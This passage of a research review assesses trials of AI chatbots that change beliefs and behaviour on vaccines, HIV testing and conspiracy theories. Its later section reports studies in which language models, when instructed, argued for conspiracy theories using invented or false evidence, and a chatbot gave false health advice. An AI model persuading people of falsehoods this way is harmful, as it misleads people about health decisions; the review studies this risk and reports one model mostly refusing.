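|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Presented to people as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| People warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

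Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard one. Two other versions tested whether the effect came from how belief was measured. One collected the first rating before people gave their evidence, and the other left that evidence out of the sentence they rated. Neither change made a detectable difference.

The intervals are wide. Each comparison with the standard version could reliably detect only a gap of 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. Warning people about the AI's aim, for example, might well reduce the effect by a few points. The results are good evidence that none of these features accounts for most of the effect, but each could account for some of it.

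An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* described the version without evidence as having no effect. In the later analysis, belief fell by 3.8 points with that version, about a third of the fall with the standard version. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second study who only chatted about an unrelated topic. The rest may come from the model's plain statement that the theory was false, its emotional appeals, or participants' wish to please it.

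In the version without evidence, the model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. If some people found that manipulative, the comparison exaggerates how much the facts contributed.

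The results for rapport are clearer. When told only to inform, the model used about as much evidence as before but far less warmth and validation, and belief fell just as much. The short replies also had less rapport, about half the words, and a third fewer factual claims. Evidently, the full amount of information was not needed to lower belief either.

Facts seem to matter in politics too. *Just the facts* cites experiments by Lin and colleagues during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which chatbots were far less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that asking a model for facts and evidence worked best.

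If this holds for vaccines, it helps to explain why official HPV pages do so well, since a leaflet can hold as many facts as a short conversation, even though it can't take turns or build rapport. But health decisions may depend less on facts than belief in a conspiracy theory does. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can directly support or contradict it. A parent may accept every fact about the HPV vaccine and still feel that a twelve-year-old is too young for it.

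In the second study of *Just the facts*, the conversation's effect was 2.8 points larger than that of a single tailored message, with an interval from about zero to 5.7. The message's effect was 79% as large as the conversation's. Dropout was 5.1% in the conversation group and 0.8% in the message group, and counting dropouts as unchanged raises the 79% to about 82%. Since nobody read a generic rebuttal, the study cannot show how much of the message's effect came from its tailoring.

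### Tailored and generic text

Tailoring can mean fitting a message to someone's personality or background, or answering the concern they have just described. Lu (2025) tested the first kind in *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*. The study randomly assigned 1,435 American adults to one of four messages: one unrelated to vaccines, a generic correction of false beliefs about vaccines, an AI-written correction tailored to extraverts, or an AI-written correction tailored to people with pseudoscientific beliefs.

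The version for extraverts reduced false beliefs about as much as the generic correction, and worked better among more extraverted people. It did not improve general attitudes to vaccination. The version for people with pseudoscientific beliefs did not work, and in some cases made attitudes worse among people who held those beliefs strongly.

The generic correction came from real-world examples and the tailored one from an AI, so the two texts differed in source as well as in tailoring. A weakness in the AI's writing could therefore have hidden a benefit of tailoring. The stronger result among extraverts avoids this problem, because everyone in that group got a message with the same aim and only its fit to them varied. It suggests that matching a message to personality has some effect, but not enough to outperform a good generic text.

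The backfire is a warning about tailoring messages to what people believe. A message that appeals to people's belief in alternative medicine can sound patronising or lend support to that belief. Answering a stated objection carries less of this risk because it does not require guessing what kind of person is reading. No health trial appears to have compared a generic AI text with an AI text written for each person's stated concern.

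### Does it matter that it is an AI?

People might accept arguments from an AI because they think it is neutral, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. If so, the same words should persuade less when they seem to come from a person.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy belief, or another belief that most experts reject, with GPT-4o for two rounds. All of the participants held the belief they discussed. Half thought they were talking to an AI, while the others read that they were talking to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone.

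Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims. But the label may have been too weak, because it never said the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, only 45% of the expert group clearly described a person, and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who had detected the AI did not change the result.

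In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result for health. Their 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. The two treatment groups debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. One group knew this, and the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the model about the fire service.

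Compared with the control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had predicted a larger drop when people knew it was an AI. People rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom than the openly labelled AI.

The size of this gap is doubtful because the researchers removed 87 people who were told their partner was human but suspected it was an AI. People who doubt what they are told about their partner may also doubt its arguments, and the researchers had no reason to remove such people from the AI group, so the groups were no longer fully comparable. The published tests imply that about 182 people remained in the human-label group. Including the 87 would shrink the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 4 if they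 had changed as much as people in the AI group did, and to under 2 if they had not changed at all.

The exclusions may not explain the whole disagreement, since Boissin and colleagues found no effect of the label whether or not they included the people who had detected the AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is involved, and that they have become warier of AI. The messages' style may also matter. The researchers had the model rewrite its replies in a human-like tone for both groups, which made the replies less polite, and people may tolerate bluntness more readily from a student than from a chatbot.

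Neither experiment supports the idea that chatbots persuade because people know they are machines. Trust in AI does seem to help. *Just the facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversation's effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. The effect was still nearly 11 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Doubts about a chatbot's neutrality may make it less persuasive. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people in the stronger of two treatments rated the model as less persuasive than the control group did (d = −0.31).

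A health agency cannot honestly present its chatbot as a person, so these results mainly help it interpret comparisons between the chatbot and an official page. If an AI label reduces the chatbot's effect by a few points on health topics, such a comparison includes that reduction, and the conversation itself may be slightly more effective than the result suggests.

### Empathy as a separate ingredient

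In *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues (2023) isolated empathy by adding it to a chatbot's answers or leaving it out. The 196 participants, all unvaccinated Dutch-speaking adults in Belgium, typed questions to a program that matched each one to the closest of 181 prepared answers. In one version, many answers also included phrases such as "Good question!" and "I understand your concern", or a reminder that the choice was the user's own. Both versions gave the same information.

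The phrases did not help. On a five-point scale of how much people felt understood and free to choose, the average was 2.94 with the phrases and 3.05 without them. Willingness to use the chatbot again or recommend it averaged 3.15 with them and 3.45 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. It also made no difference whether a well-known vaccine expert or a group of ordinary people had endorsed the chatbot.

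Trzebiński and colleagues found that sympathetic phrases made people feel less understood and less free when the chatbot often replied that it did not understand the question. People could well be irritated by sympathy from a program that has just failed to understand them. But 152 of the 196 people never saw this reply, so the finding depends on the other 44. The frequency of this reply was also the only one of four measures of conversation quality to give a significant result. Any resulting effect on vaccination intentions was marginal. Modern language models rarely give this reply, so the problem should be less common now.

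### Why chat logs cannot settle the question

Researchers have the full text of every conversation, so they can look for features that go with larger changes. In the HPV trial, Sehgal and colleagues found that parents whose chatbot had emphasised collective benefits or outside support for the vaccine tended to have higher intentions to vaccinate afterwards, while parents who had more personal, empathy-focused exchanges tended to have lower ones. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal, because what parents wrote helped to shape what the chatbot said.

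Suppose empathy adds 2 points to every parent's gain, but the chatbot uses it mostly with parents who sound upset, and they are harder to persuade. Conversations with more empathy could then show smaller average gains, even though empathy helped every parent who received it.

| Invented trial | With empathy | Without empathy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 upset parents | 80 parents, gain of 6 | 20 parents, gain of 4 |
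| 100 calm parents | 20 parents, gain of 16 | 80 parents, gain of 14 |
| Everyone | Average gain of 8 | Average gain of 12 |

Empathy helps in both rows, but conversations with empathy look 4 points worse overall because most of them involved upset parents. Comparing parents who had the same intention score at the start would correct this only if that score reflected how upset they were. Much of the difference in how upset parents are may emerge only after the conversation begins.

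*Just the facts* reports a similar analysis. Belief fell more in conversations with more evidence, and rapport made no difference. The researchers analyzed only the model's first message, which reduces the problem because the participant's replies could not have influenced it. But the model had already read the participant's own account of the theory. Someone who gives specific, checkable reasons invites a factual rebuttal and may also be easier to persuade with one. The randomly assigned instructions are better evidence because the assignment did not depend on what the participant wrote.

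Participants whose belief had fallen mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. These explanations may be unreliable, because people do not always know why they changed their minds, and they may credit evidence rather than a friendly tone because it sounds more respectable.

To test the effect of empathy properly, researchers would randomly assign which participants talk to a model instructed to be empathetic, then compare everyone in that group with everyone in the group without the instruction. They would have to include conversations in which the model did not follow the instruction, because dropping those would again let participants' behavior affect which conversations are compared.

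### The missing transcript experiment

No published health trial appears to have compared a language-model dialogue with a yoked transcript, meaning a transcript of another participant's dialogue. The British experiment by Brand and Stafford comes closest, but its dialogues were prepared in advance. Trzebiński and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and Sundar in which people read a scripted conversation between a user and a chatbot. It compared ways of expressing empathy and did not compare reading with chatting.

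Randomly assigning readers to transcripts would also make the chat logs more informative, because an upset reader would be no more likely than a calm one to get an empathetic conversation. If empathetic transcripts persuaded readers less, the cause could not be the readers' own mood, though it could be something else in those transcripts, such as the objections the original parent raised.

A parent who reads a transcript of someone else's conversation may be persuaded by seeing another hesitant parent change their mind, which a live chat cannot offer, or may get bored reading about a stranger's allergies. Any difference in effect between the transcript and the live chat would therefore reflect these reactions as well as the loss of taking part.

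The cost of recruiting enough people is probably one reason for the gap in the evidence. If answers varied as much as those on stool tests did in the colorectal trial, a study would need about 800 people in each group to detect a 3-point step with 80% power. Testing all five conditions on the ladder would take around 4,000 people, over four times as many as that trial had.

### Should both groups get the same time?

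Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison should give leaflet readers as much time as chatbot users. The case for matching is that the extra time, rather than the conversation itself, could explain a chatbot's advantage. Some evidence supports this. In the experiment on genetically modified food, time spent on the material helped explain the improvement in attitudes. In the British vaccine experiment, people who read for longer than the median of four minutes improved more than others in their attitudes, though not in their intentions. If reading time explains the advantage, an agency could improve its page instead of building a chatbot.

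The opposing argument is that a chatbot works partly by holding people's attention for longer. Brand and Stafford lean towards this view. They note that users of the French chatbot stayed longer than their own readers did, although the information was almost identical, and suggest that holding attention may be a chatbot's main strength. On this view, time is a mediator, a step on the path from the chatbot to the change in belief, and equalising it removes part of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

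The evidence that chatbots hold attention better, which this argument relies on, is mixed. In the experiment on genetically modified food, people spent longer on the full list of rebuttals than with the chatbot. In the HPV trial, parents spent longer with the default chatbot than with the official text, but more of the chatbot group dropped out. Comparisons of attention should therefore account for dropouts.

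Adding each person's minutes to the regression does not solve the problem. People decide how long to stay, and someone who reads about a vaccine for six minutes was probably already more open to it than someone who leaves after one. The result would have the same flaw as the comparison of empathetic conversations.

A trial could answer both sides by randomly assigning the format and the time rule separately. Each person would get either the page or the chatbot, and would either be free to leave at any time or have to stay for five minutes. Suppose the chatbot led by 6 points when people could leave and by 1 point when they had to stay. For an agency that can't make anyone stay, the chatbot's advantage would be 6 points, even though most of it would disappear if people gave the page the same attention.

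## Field trials that measured behaviour

Most of the trials so far paid people to spend a few minutes reading or chatting, then asked what they believed or intended. Four others sent chatbots to people's phones and counted vaccinations, appointments or HIV tests over the following weeks or months. In three, more people did these things after getting the chatbot than after usual care, a reminder or a video. In the fourth, a chatbot did nearly as well as human counsellors. But only one of the four chatbots clearly ran on a large language model, and all four offered practical help as well as information.

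### The Chinese school trial

In 2024 Hou and colleagues tested an HPV chatbot on parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 at ten schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. None of the girls had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it. The researchers randomly assigned 90 classes to the chatbot and 90 to usual care, and analysed results for 2,671 parents.

For each question parents asked the chatbot, software pulled relevant passages from a database that public health experts had checked, and GPT-4 based its answer on them. The database covered safety, effectiveness and common rumours, as well as prices, clinic locations and how to book. Parents could choose between an "expert", which gave detailed answers with references, and a warmer "nurse". They could open the chatbot in the messaging app WeChat at any time for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days.

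| Within two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) | Risk difference | Ratio | Parents per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination or appointment | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) | 5.3 points | 3.9 | 19 |
| Appointment only | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) | 4.1 points | 3.3 | 25 |
| Vaccination | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1.2 points | 18 | 81 |
| Consulted a health professional | 635 (49.1%) | 242 (17.6%) | 31.5 points | 2.8 | 3 |

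The last column is 1 divided by the risk difference. For the main outcome, 1 ÷ 0.053 is about 19, so offering the chatbot to 19 parents led to about one extra vaccination or appointment. After adjusting for the families' characteristics, the ratio was 3.85 (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 5.97).

Four-fifths of the chatbot group's 92 events were appointments, which parents reported themselves. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records, but there was no single booking system for checking appointments. Counting appointments was reasonable because many parents wanted the vaccine that covers nine types of HPV, and the wait for it was often six months or more, but some appointments fall through. The trial's registry entry, Fudan University's *Effectiveness of Vaccine Chatbot on HPV Vaccine Awareness and Vaccination in China*, includes a plan to collect vaccination status after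 four months, but the published results cover only the two weeks.

The analysis also left out 633 parents, about 19% of each group, whom the researchers lost track of or whose answers they could not match or use. Hou and colleagues call it an intention-to-treat analysis, but a strict one would include these parents. If none of them booked or vaccinated, the rates would be 5.7% and 1.5%, and it would take about 23 parents instead of 19 to produce one extra booking or vaccination.

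The gain in consultations is very large for a two-week period, and it also comes from parents' own reports. Some parents may have counted their chats with the chatbot as consultations, since it played an expert and a nurse.

*New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), describes the effect as especially pronounced in rural areas, where the adjusted ratio was 8.81. That ratio is high because only 3 of the 428 rural parents in the usual-care group had booked a vaccination or had their child vaccinated. The gain was 5.8 percentage points in rural areas, 6.2 in the smaller city and 4.0 in Shanghai, so there is little sign that the chatbot helped rural families most.

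### Why randomising classes widens the uncertainty

A cluster randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as school classes, at random. This makes it harder for parents in the comparison group to get the chatbot from someone in their daughter's class, though girls in different classes at the same school could still talk to each other.

The drawback is that parents in one class share a teacher, a school and probably the same local clinics, so their decisions tend to be alike. Fifteen parents from one class therefore provide less information than fifteen from different classes. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this similarity. It is 0 if parents in the same class are no more alike than other parents, and 1 if everyone in a class does the same thing. The loss of information is called the design effect:

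design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of parents per class. Hou and colleagues planned for 11 parents per class and an ICC of 0.05, which gives a design effect of 1.5. The actual trial had about 15 parents per class and an ICC of 0.113, so the design effect was about 2.6. The 2,671 parents therefore provided roughly as much information as 1,040 individually randomised parents.

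Standard errors grow by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, which is about 1.6 here. If every parent had decided independently, the 95% confidence interval for the risk difference would run from about 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Multiplying its width by 1.6 gives about 2.8 to 7.8 points, or one extra event for every 13 to 36 parents.

The published interval for the ratio is narrower than this implies, and about as wide as it would be if parents had decided independently. This may be because the analysis adjusted for school, grade and region, which explain some of the similarity within classes. By either calculation, chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

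### What "usual care" contained

Sources describe the comparison group differently. Hou and colleagues define its usual care as the HPV vaccine promotion already going on locally, with nothing added. LSHTM calls this "standard health promotion", while the registry entry labels the group "No Intervention".

These descriptions are probably compatible, because the researchers gave the comparison group nothing while local clinics and health agencies continued their usual work. A registry entry on Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, uses the terms the same way for another HPV chatbot trial, whose "No Intervention" group receives standard care.

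The paper does not describe the local promotion in detail, so parents in the usual-care group may have read a good leaflet, a poor one or none. The trial shows what a chatbot and regular invitations to use it add to existing services. It cannot show whether a leaflet sent to the same parents every four days would have done as well, though the strong results for official text in the Penn trial suggest it might have.

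A planned University of Hong Kong trial in Japan, *Enhancing Health Literacy Through AI-Powered Chatbot*, will give caregivers information about HPV vaccination through either a chatbot or a leaflet. They can keep using it for two weeks. Japan's health ministry already publishes the leaflet, according to the copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

### A scripted chatbot in Argentina

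In *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, Brown, Barrera and colleagues (2024) randomised 249,705 adults in Chaco, a poor province where only a third of eligible people had received a COVID-19 booster. One group got a chatbot on WhatsApp, another got a single static WhatsApp message encouraging them to have their next dose, and the third got nothing.

People answered the chatbot by choosing from menus. It did five things:

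- told them whether they were due for a dose, using the government's vaccination database
- found their nearest vaccination centres
- asked them to choose when and where to go
- reminded them the day before
- sent a link to directions.

Within four weeks, 0.70% of the group sent no message had their next dose, according to national vaccination records. The one-way reminder raised this by 0.57 percentage points and the chatbot by 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 1.77), about one point more. The chatbot produced one extra vaccination for every 64 people compared with no message, and one for every 101 compared with the reminder. Brown and colleagues put the cost at $46 per extra vaccination.

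This trial provides some of the cleanest evidence on any health chatbot. The outcome came from official records, so nobody could drop out by skipping a survey. The researchers did not ask for consent or expect people to realise they were in a trial, which makes a demand effect unlikely. The analysis included everyone assigned to the chatbot, although only 25% clicked past the first message and about 4% reached the end.

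But the trial provides very little evidence about persuasion by a language model, because the chatbot did not generate any text or argue against anyone's doubts. It was also for people who had already had at least one dose, because the researchers wanted to help those who were not strongly opposed to vaccination. The trial tested a two-way service that makes getting vaccinated easier. Brown and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the practical functions or the two-way format made the difference. A static message with the nearest centre's address and opening hours might have produced part of the gain.

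### Pneumococcal vaccination in Hong Kong

Pneumococcal vaccines protect against a bacterium that can cause pneumonia. They are free for older people in Hong Kong, but only about a third had received one in 2023. For *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 374 unvaccinated people aged 65 or over by calling random household phone numbers.

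The hybrid chatbot combined a script with a system for answering questions. At each of four monthly sessions, it asked whether people intended to get vaccinated in the next year and whether they planned to do so in the next month. People who did not intend to get vaccinated saw a video of a doctor explaining the risks of the disease. Those who intended to but had no plan for the next month saw the same doctor discuss safety, along with older people describing their mild side effects. Those who were ready got details of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place. Anyone could also type or speak a question, and the software matched its keywords to a prepared answer.

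In the comparison group, a chatbot sent a link each month to a standard three-minute video in which the same doctor covered the same main points. Project staff answered any questions within a day. The trial is one of the few to compare an interactive chatbot with a fixed health message and measure vaccination.

A year after the programme ended, 55 of the 187 people in the hybrid group (29.4%) had received the vaccine, compared with 35 of 187 (18.7%) in the video group. The difference of 10.7 percentage points equals about one extra vaccination for every nine people, though the 95% confidence interval for that nine runs from 5 to 48. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent a photo of the receipt. These percentages count people who dropped out as unvaccinated, which slightly disadvantages the hybrid chatbot because its group had a few more dropouts.

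Wang and colleagues suggest that the tailored content and the instant answers may both have helped, but they did not test either alone. Instant answers can only have directly helped people who asked a question, and 117 of the 187 people never did. The hybrid chatbot also got more people to complete at least one session (80%, compared with 58% in the video group). If only people who completed a session got vaccinated, and did so at the same rate in both groups, this difference alone would have raised uptake from 18.7% to about 26%. Much of the chatbot's advantage may therefore have come from getting more people to complete a session.

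### HIV self-testing

*Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with human counsellors. The 531 participants were men in Hong Kong who have sex with men. All of them watched a promotional video and could order a free self-testing kit. One group could then get instructions and counselling from a chatbot at any hour, while the other had to make an appointment with a trained person.

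Over six months, 81.2% of the chatbot group and 85.7% of the counsellor group reported using a self-test. The researchers ran a noninferiority test, which is like an equivalence test but checks only whether the new service could be worse by more than a chosen margin. They had set the margin at 10 percentage points, and the chatbot passed because the published interval for the difference runs from 9.8 points worse to 0.8 points better.

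The result passed narrowly. The published figures imply that the reported interval is a 90% interval. A 95% interval would run from about 10.8 points worse to 1.8 points better, putting its worse end just beyond the margin.

The chatbot did better on counselling. About 74% of everyone assigned to it both tested and received counselling, compared with 54% of those assigned to a person. Chen and colleagues think not needing an appointment helped, and that some men may have preferred to answer questions about their sex lives without another person judging them.

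The researchers used telephone surveys to find out whether men had tested. The chatbot's history and the counsellors' records showed how men had used each service, but the only evidence that men had tested without support was their own report. The trial also had no group without support, because the researchers thought it unethical to withhold a service that already worked. The trial shows that a chatbot can do much of a counsellor's job, but without that group it can't show that a chatbot makes people more likely to test than a leaflet in the box would.

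### Why these trials found changes in behaviour

The Penn HPV trial found no detectable effect on vaccination. Longer conversations do not explain why the Chinese trial's result was different, because its median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about the same as the three-minute minimum that Sehgal and colleagues set.

Part of the contrast comes from differences in precision. The pneumococcal chatbot's odds ratio for vaccination, 1.81, is close to the 1.72 for the default chatbot in the Penn trial, though only the pneumococcal result was statistically significant. The Argentine chatbot's odds ratio of about 3.3 falls just inside the Penn trial's wide interval. Only the Chinese result, at about 4.1, is clearly outside it, and that figure includes appointments.

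The link sent to Chinese parents every four days also reminded them about the vaccine, and the usual-care group got nothing similar. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have raised interest, and their figures give some reason to take this seriously. The chatbot's logs showed conversations for 1,051 parents, of whom 69 (6.6%) booked or vaccinated, compared with 23 (9.5%) of the other 243 parents in the chatbot group. If the conversations were responsible for the whole effect, the rate among parents who never had one should have been close to the usual-care group's 1.8%. Many of the 243 may have used the chatbot without the logs showing it, because they typed their details wrongly or another family member used it, but all of them should have received the reminders.

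Only the Argentine trial tested whether the chatbot's effect came from reminding people. Its one-way reminder produced 37% of the chatbot's effect, so a reminder can account for a good part of such a result, though not all of it in that trial. The share could be higher for the Chinese parents, who got several reminders rather than one.

A chatbot can raise vaccination without changing anyone's mind if it gives willing people practical help to act. The Chinese results fit this well. About 73% of parents were willing to vaccinate at the start. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, and the groups did not differ detectably in willingness or in confidence in the vaccine. Parents in the chatbot group did learn more, gaining 0.7 points more than the usual-care group on a 10-point test of facts and rumours. However, the willingness measure combined "willing" and "strongly willing" parents, so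 it would miss a shift from one to the other.

Evidence from cancer screening supports the same conclusion. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing*, a paper on colorectal screening in the Azores, describes two trials of text reminders in Catalonia. Among people who had collected a stool-test kit but not returned it, reminders raised completion from 53.7% to 64.2%. Texts to everyone who had ignored the first invitation did not raise participation, and the researchers stopped that trial early.

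In the pneumococcal trial, however, only 14 of the 187 people in the hybrid group planned at the start to get vaccinated within a month, so nearly everyone first got a video about risks or safety instead of hospital details. Some of that chatbot's effect probably came from changing minds, or from getting people to watch the video.

No published trial has compared the same chatbot with and without booking help. The Argentine team has registered a trial that may come close to this comparison. *Why do chatbots work* (ISRCTN) will test different chatbot functions in the province of Tucumán, including planning prompts, reminders that people set themselves, and information on where and when to get a COVID-19 or flu vaccine.

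Being able to return to a chatbot could help people who need time to decide, but the typical parent in the Chinese trial logged in only once. Parents who used the chatbot more often were about twice as likely to book or vaccinate, but some may well have already decided and returned only to look up a clinic. In the pneumococcal trial, both groups were offered four monthly sessions and completed about one and a half on average, so the number of sessions cannot explain the difference between the groups.

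Class teachers recruited the Chinese parents, and 81% of the chatbot group used the chatbot. In Argentina, where the chatbot's first message arrived unprompted, 25% clicked through. The Chinese parents had also agreed to take part in a study, so this comparison is weak evidence that a trusted introduction increases use. None of the four trials varied who introduced the chatbot. Teachers also recruited the usual-care group, so their involvement alone cannot explain the difference in vaccination.

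**Supply and cost.** Free vaccines and home delivery of test kits removed obvious obstacles in Hong Kong. Only 16% of the men in the HIV trial had used a self-test in the six months before it, but more than 80% of each group used one during it. This suggests that the kits and support mattered far more than whether a person or a chatbot gave the support. The Chinese trial shows that a free product is not essential, since parents had to pay about $48 a dose for a domestic vaccine or $183 for the imported one. Cost and shortages may still explain why half of the parents consulted a professional but so few went further. Researchers have not randomised price or supply alongside a chatbot.

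A long follow-up may have contributed to the pneumococcal trial's result. It cannot explain the Chinese and Argentine results, because those trials lasted only two and four weeks, whereas the Penn trial followed parents for 45 days. In China, counting appointments probably made more difference than the length of follow-up.

A chatbot used in a real service may not change behaviour. The review *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* describes a trial of a chatbot that promoted PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, to adolescent males who have sex with men. Fewer of them scheduled a clinic visit or started the medicine than in groups where peers spread the word. Another review, *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Increase Preventive Care Uptake*, found that automated messages and calls to older adults significantly raised vaccination or screening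 compared with usual care in only 4 of 12 trials.

The most useful test now planned is Xiamen University's *Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot in Improving HPV Vaccine Awareness*, which aims to randomise 36,000 female university students and parents of schoolgirls in China to a chatbot, videos about the vaccine, both or neither. Because vaccination is an outcome, the trial could show whether a language-model chatbot gets more people vaccinated than videos do, and whether it adds anything for people who have also seen the videos. To separate the effect of conversation from that of practical help, both formats would need to include the same booking information and the same number of reminders.

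## When the chatbot's health claims are wrong

In the health trials described so far, researchers mostly gave the chatbot a goal that medical evidence supports, such as encouraging parents to vaccinate a child. The chatbots' success is therefore not evidence that conversation persuades people of true claims more easily than false ones. To test that, researchers need to have a chatbot argue for false claims as well as against them.

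### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran this test with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0-to-100 scale. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

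The table shows how many points belief moved in the intended direction. Only the version told to be accurate was forbidden to invent evidence.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
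| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it. Its standard safeguards made little difference, because it almost always argued for the theory when told to. Models with a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive. Claude's share was about half that of Gemini or Grok, but it raised belief in the theory at least as much.

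The experiments had no control group. In the first one, the two groups ended up about 26 points further apart than they started, and measuring that change does not require a control group. Splitting it into a rise of 13.6 points in one group and a fall of 12.1 in the other assumes that ratings would otherwise not have changed, which is reasonable for people who started near the middle of the scale.

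Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. They became much less willing to share posts supporting a theory after the model argued against it, while arguing for it had little effect on what they would share. This is reassuring about the spread of rumours but less so about health, because a false belief can lead a parent to skip a vaccination even if they never share it.

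### Accuracy instructions, refusals and corrections

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by more than half when it argued for a theory, but barely changed its effect when it argued against one. This comparison was not randomised, and the people who talked with the restricted version were about 11 years younger on average than those who talked with the unrestricted one. But arguing against the theories worked about as well in both groups, so the age difference probably doesn't explain why arguing for them became less effective.

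Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the effect was 64% of the standard version's.

A model can mislead people with mostly true statements. Even in the most accurate quarter of the standard GPT-4o conversations, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.5 points. A chatbot could similarly mislead people about a vaccine by describing a real side effect at length without saying how rare it is, and checking each sentence separately would not catch the omission.

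Of the four models tested in that experiment, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly resisted instructions to argue for a theory. It argued for the theory in 21% of those conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and refused outright in most of the others. Belief fell by 14 points in the group it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build this resistance into a capable model. Newer models have since overtaken all four and may behave differently.

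Costello and colleagues also corrected the participants they had misled. They warned them in writing that the AI might have used false information, then had GPT-4o rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

This shows that the new beliefs were not yet firmly held, but the conditions for correcting them were nearly ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a model that could draw on the whole earlier conversation. People who have just learned that a chatbot misled them also have an obvious reason to give a lower rating. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot at home may never learn that it was wrong.

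It is uncertain how much of this carries over to health. The combined effect of arguing for and against varied widely between theories, from 18 points for an Area 51 cover-up to 39 for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, so there is no reason to expect the same figures for a vaccine. People can also ask a doctor about a vaccine, but few know anyone who could settle a question about Area 51. Still, the likely mechanism applies to medicine too, because people in a five-minute chat see a series of specific, confident claims and have little chance to check them, whatever the subject.

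### A friendly chatbot with false advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them misinformation. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, Liao told Penn State's Jonathan McVerry for *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026).

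The assistant, Aida, was a prepared script, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report. The more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter. The plainer version did none of this. Afterwards, people rated how credible the information was, how much they trusted Aida, and how machine-like or human it seemed.

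People trusted the conversational version more because it seemed less like a rigid, unfeeling machine. It did not make them think Aida was more accurate or objective. The increase in trust is more certain than the reason for it, because people were randomly assigned a version but their perceptions of it could not be randomized.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the advice. Some had no way to check, some saw a cue they could not act on, some had to click a button to check, and some could choose whether to check. The cue alone made almost no difference. People who checked found the information less credible, which reduced their trust in Aida. Of the 122 people who could choose, 61 checked.

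People who chose to check the advice may already have been suspicious of it, so the compulsory button is the better test of what checking does. But the advice was always wrong, so this didn't test whether checking correct advice also makes people doubt it. If it does, a button like this could do harm as well as good.

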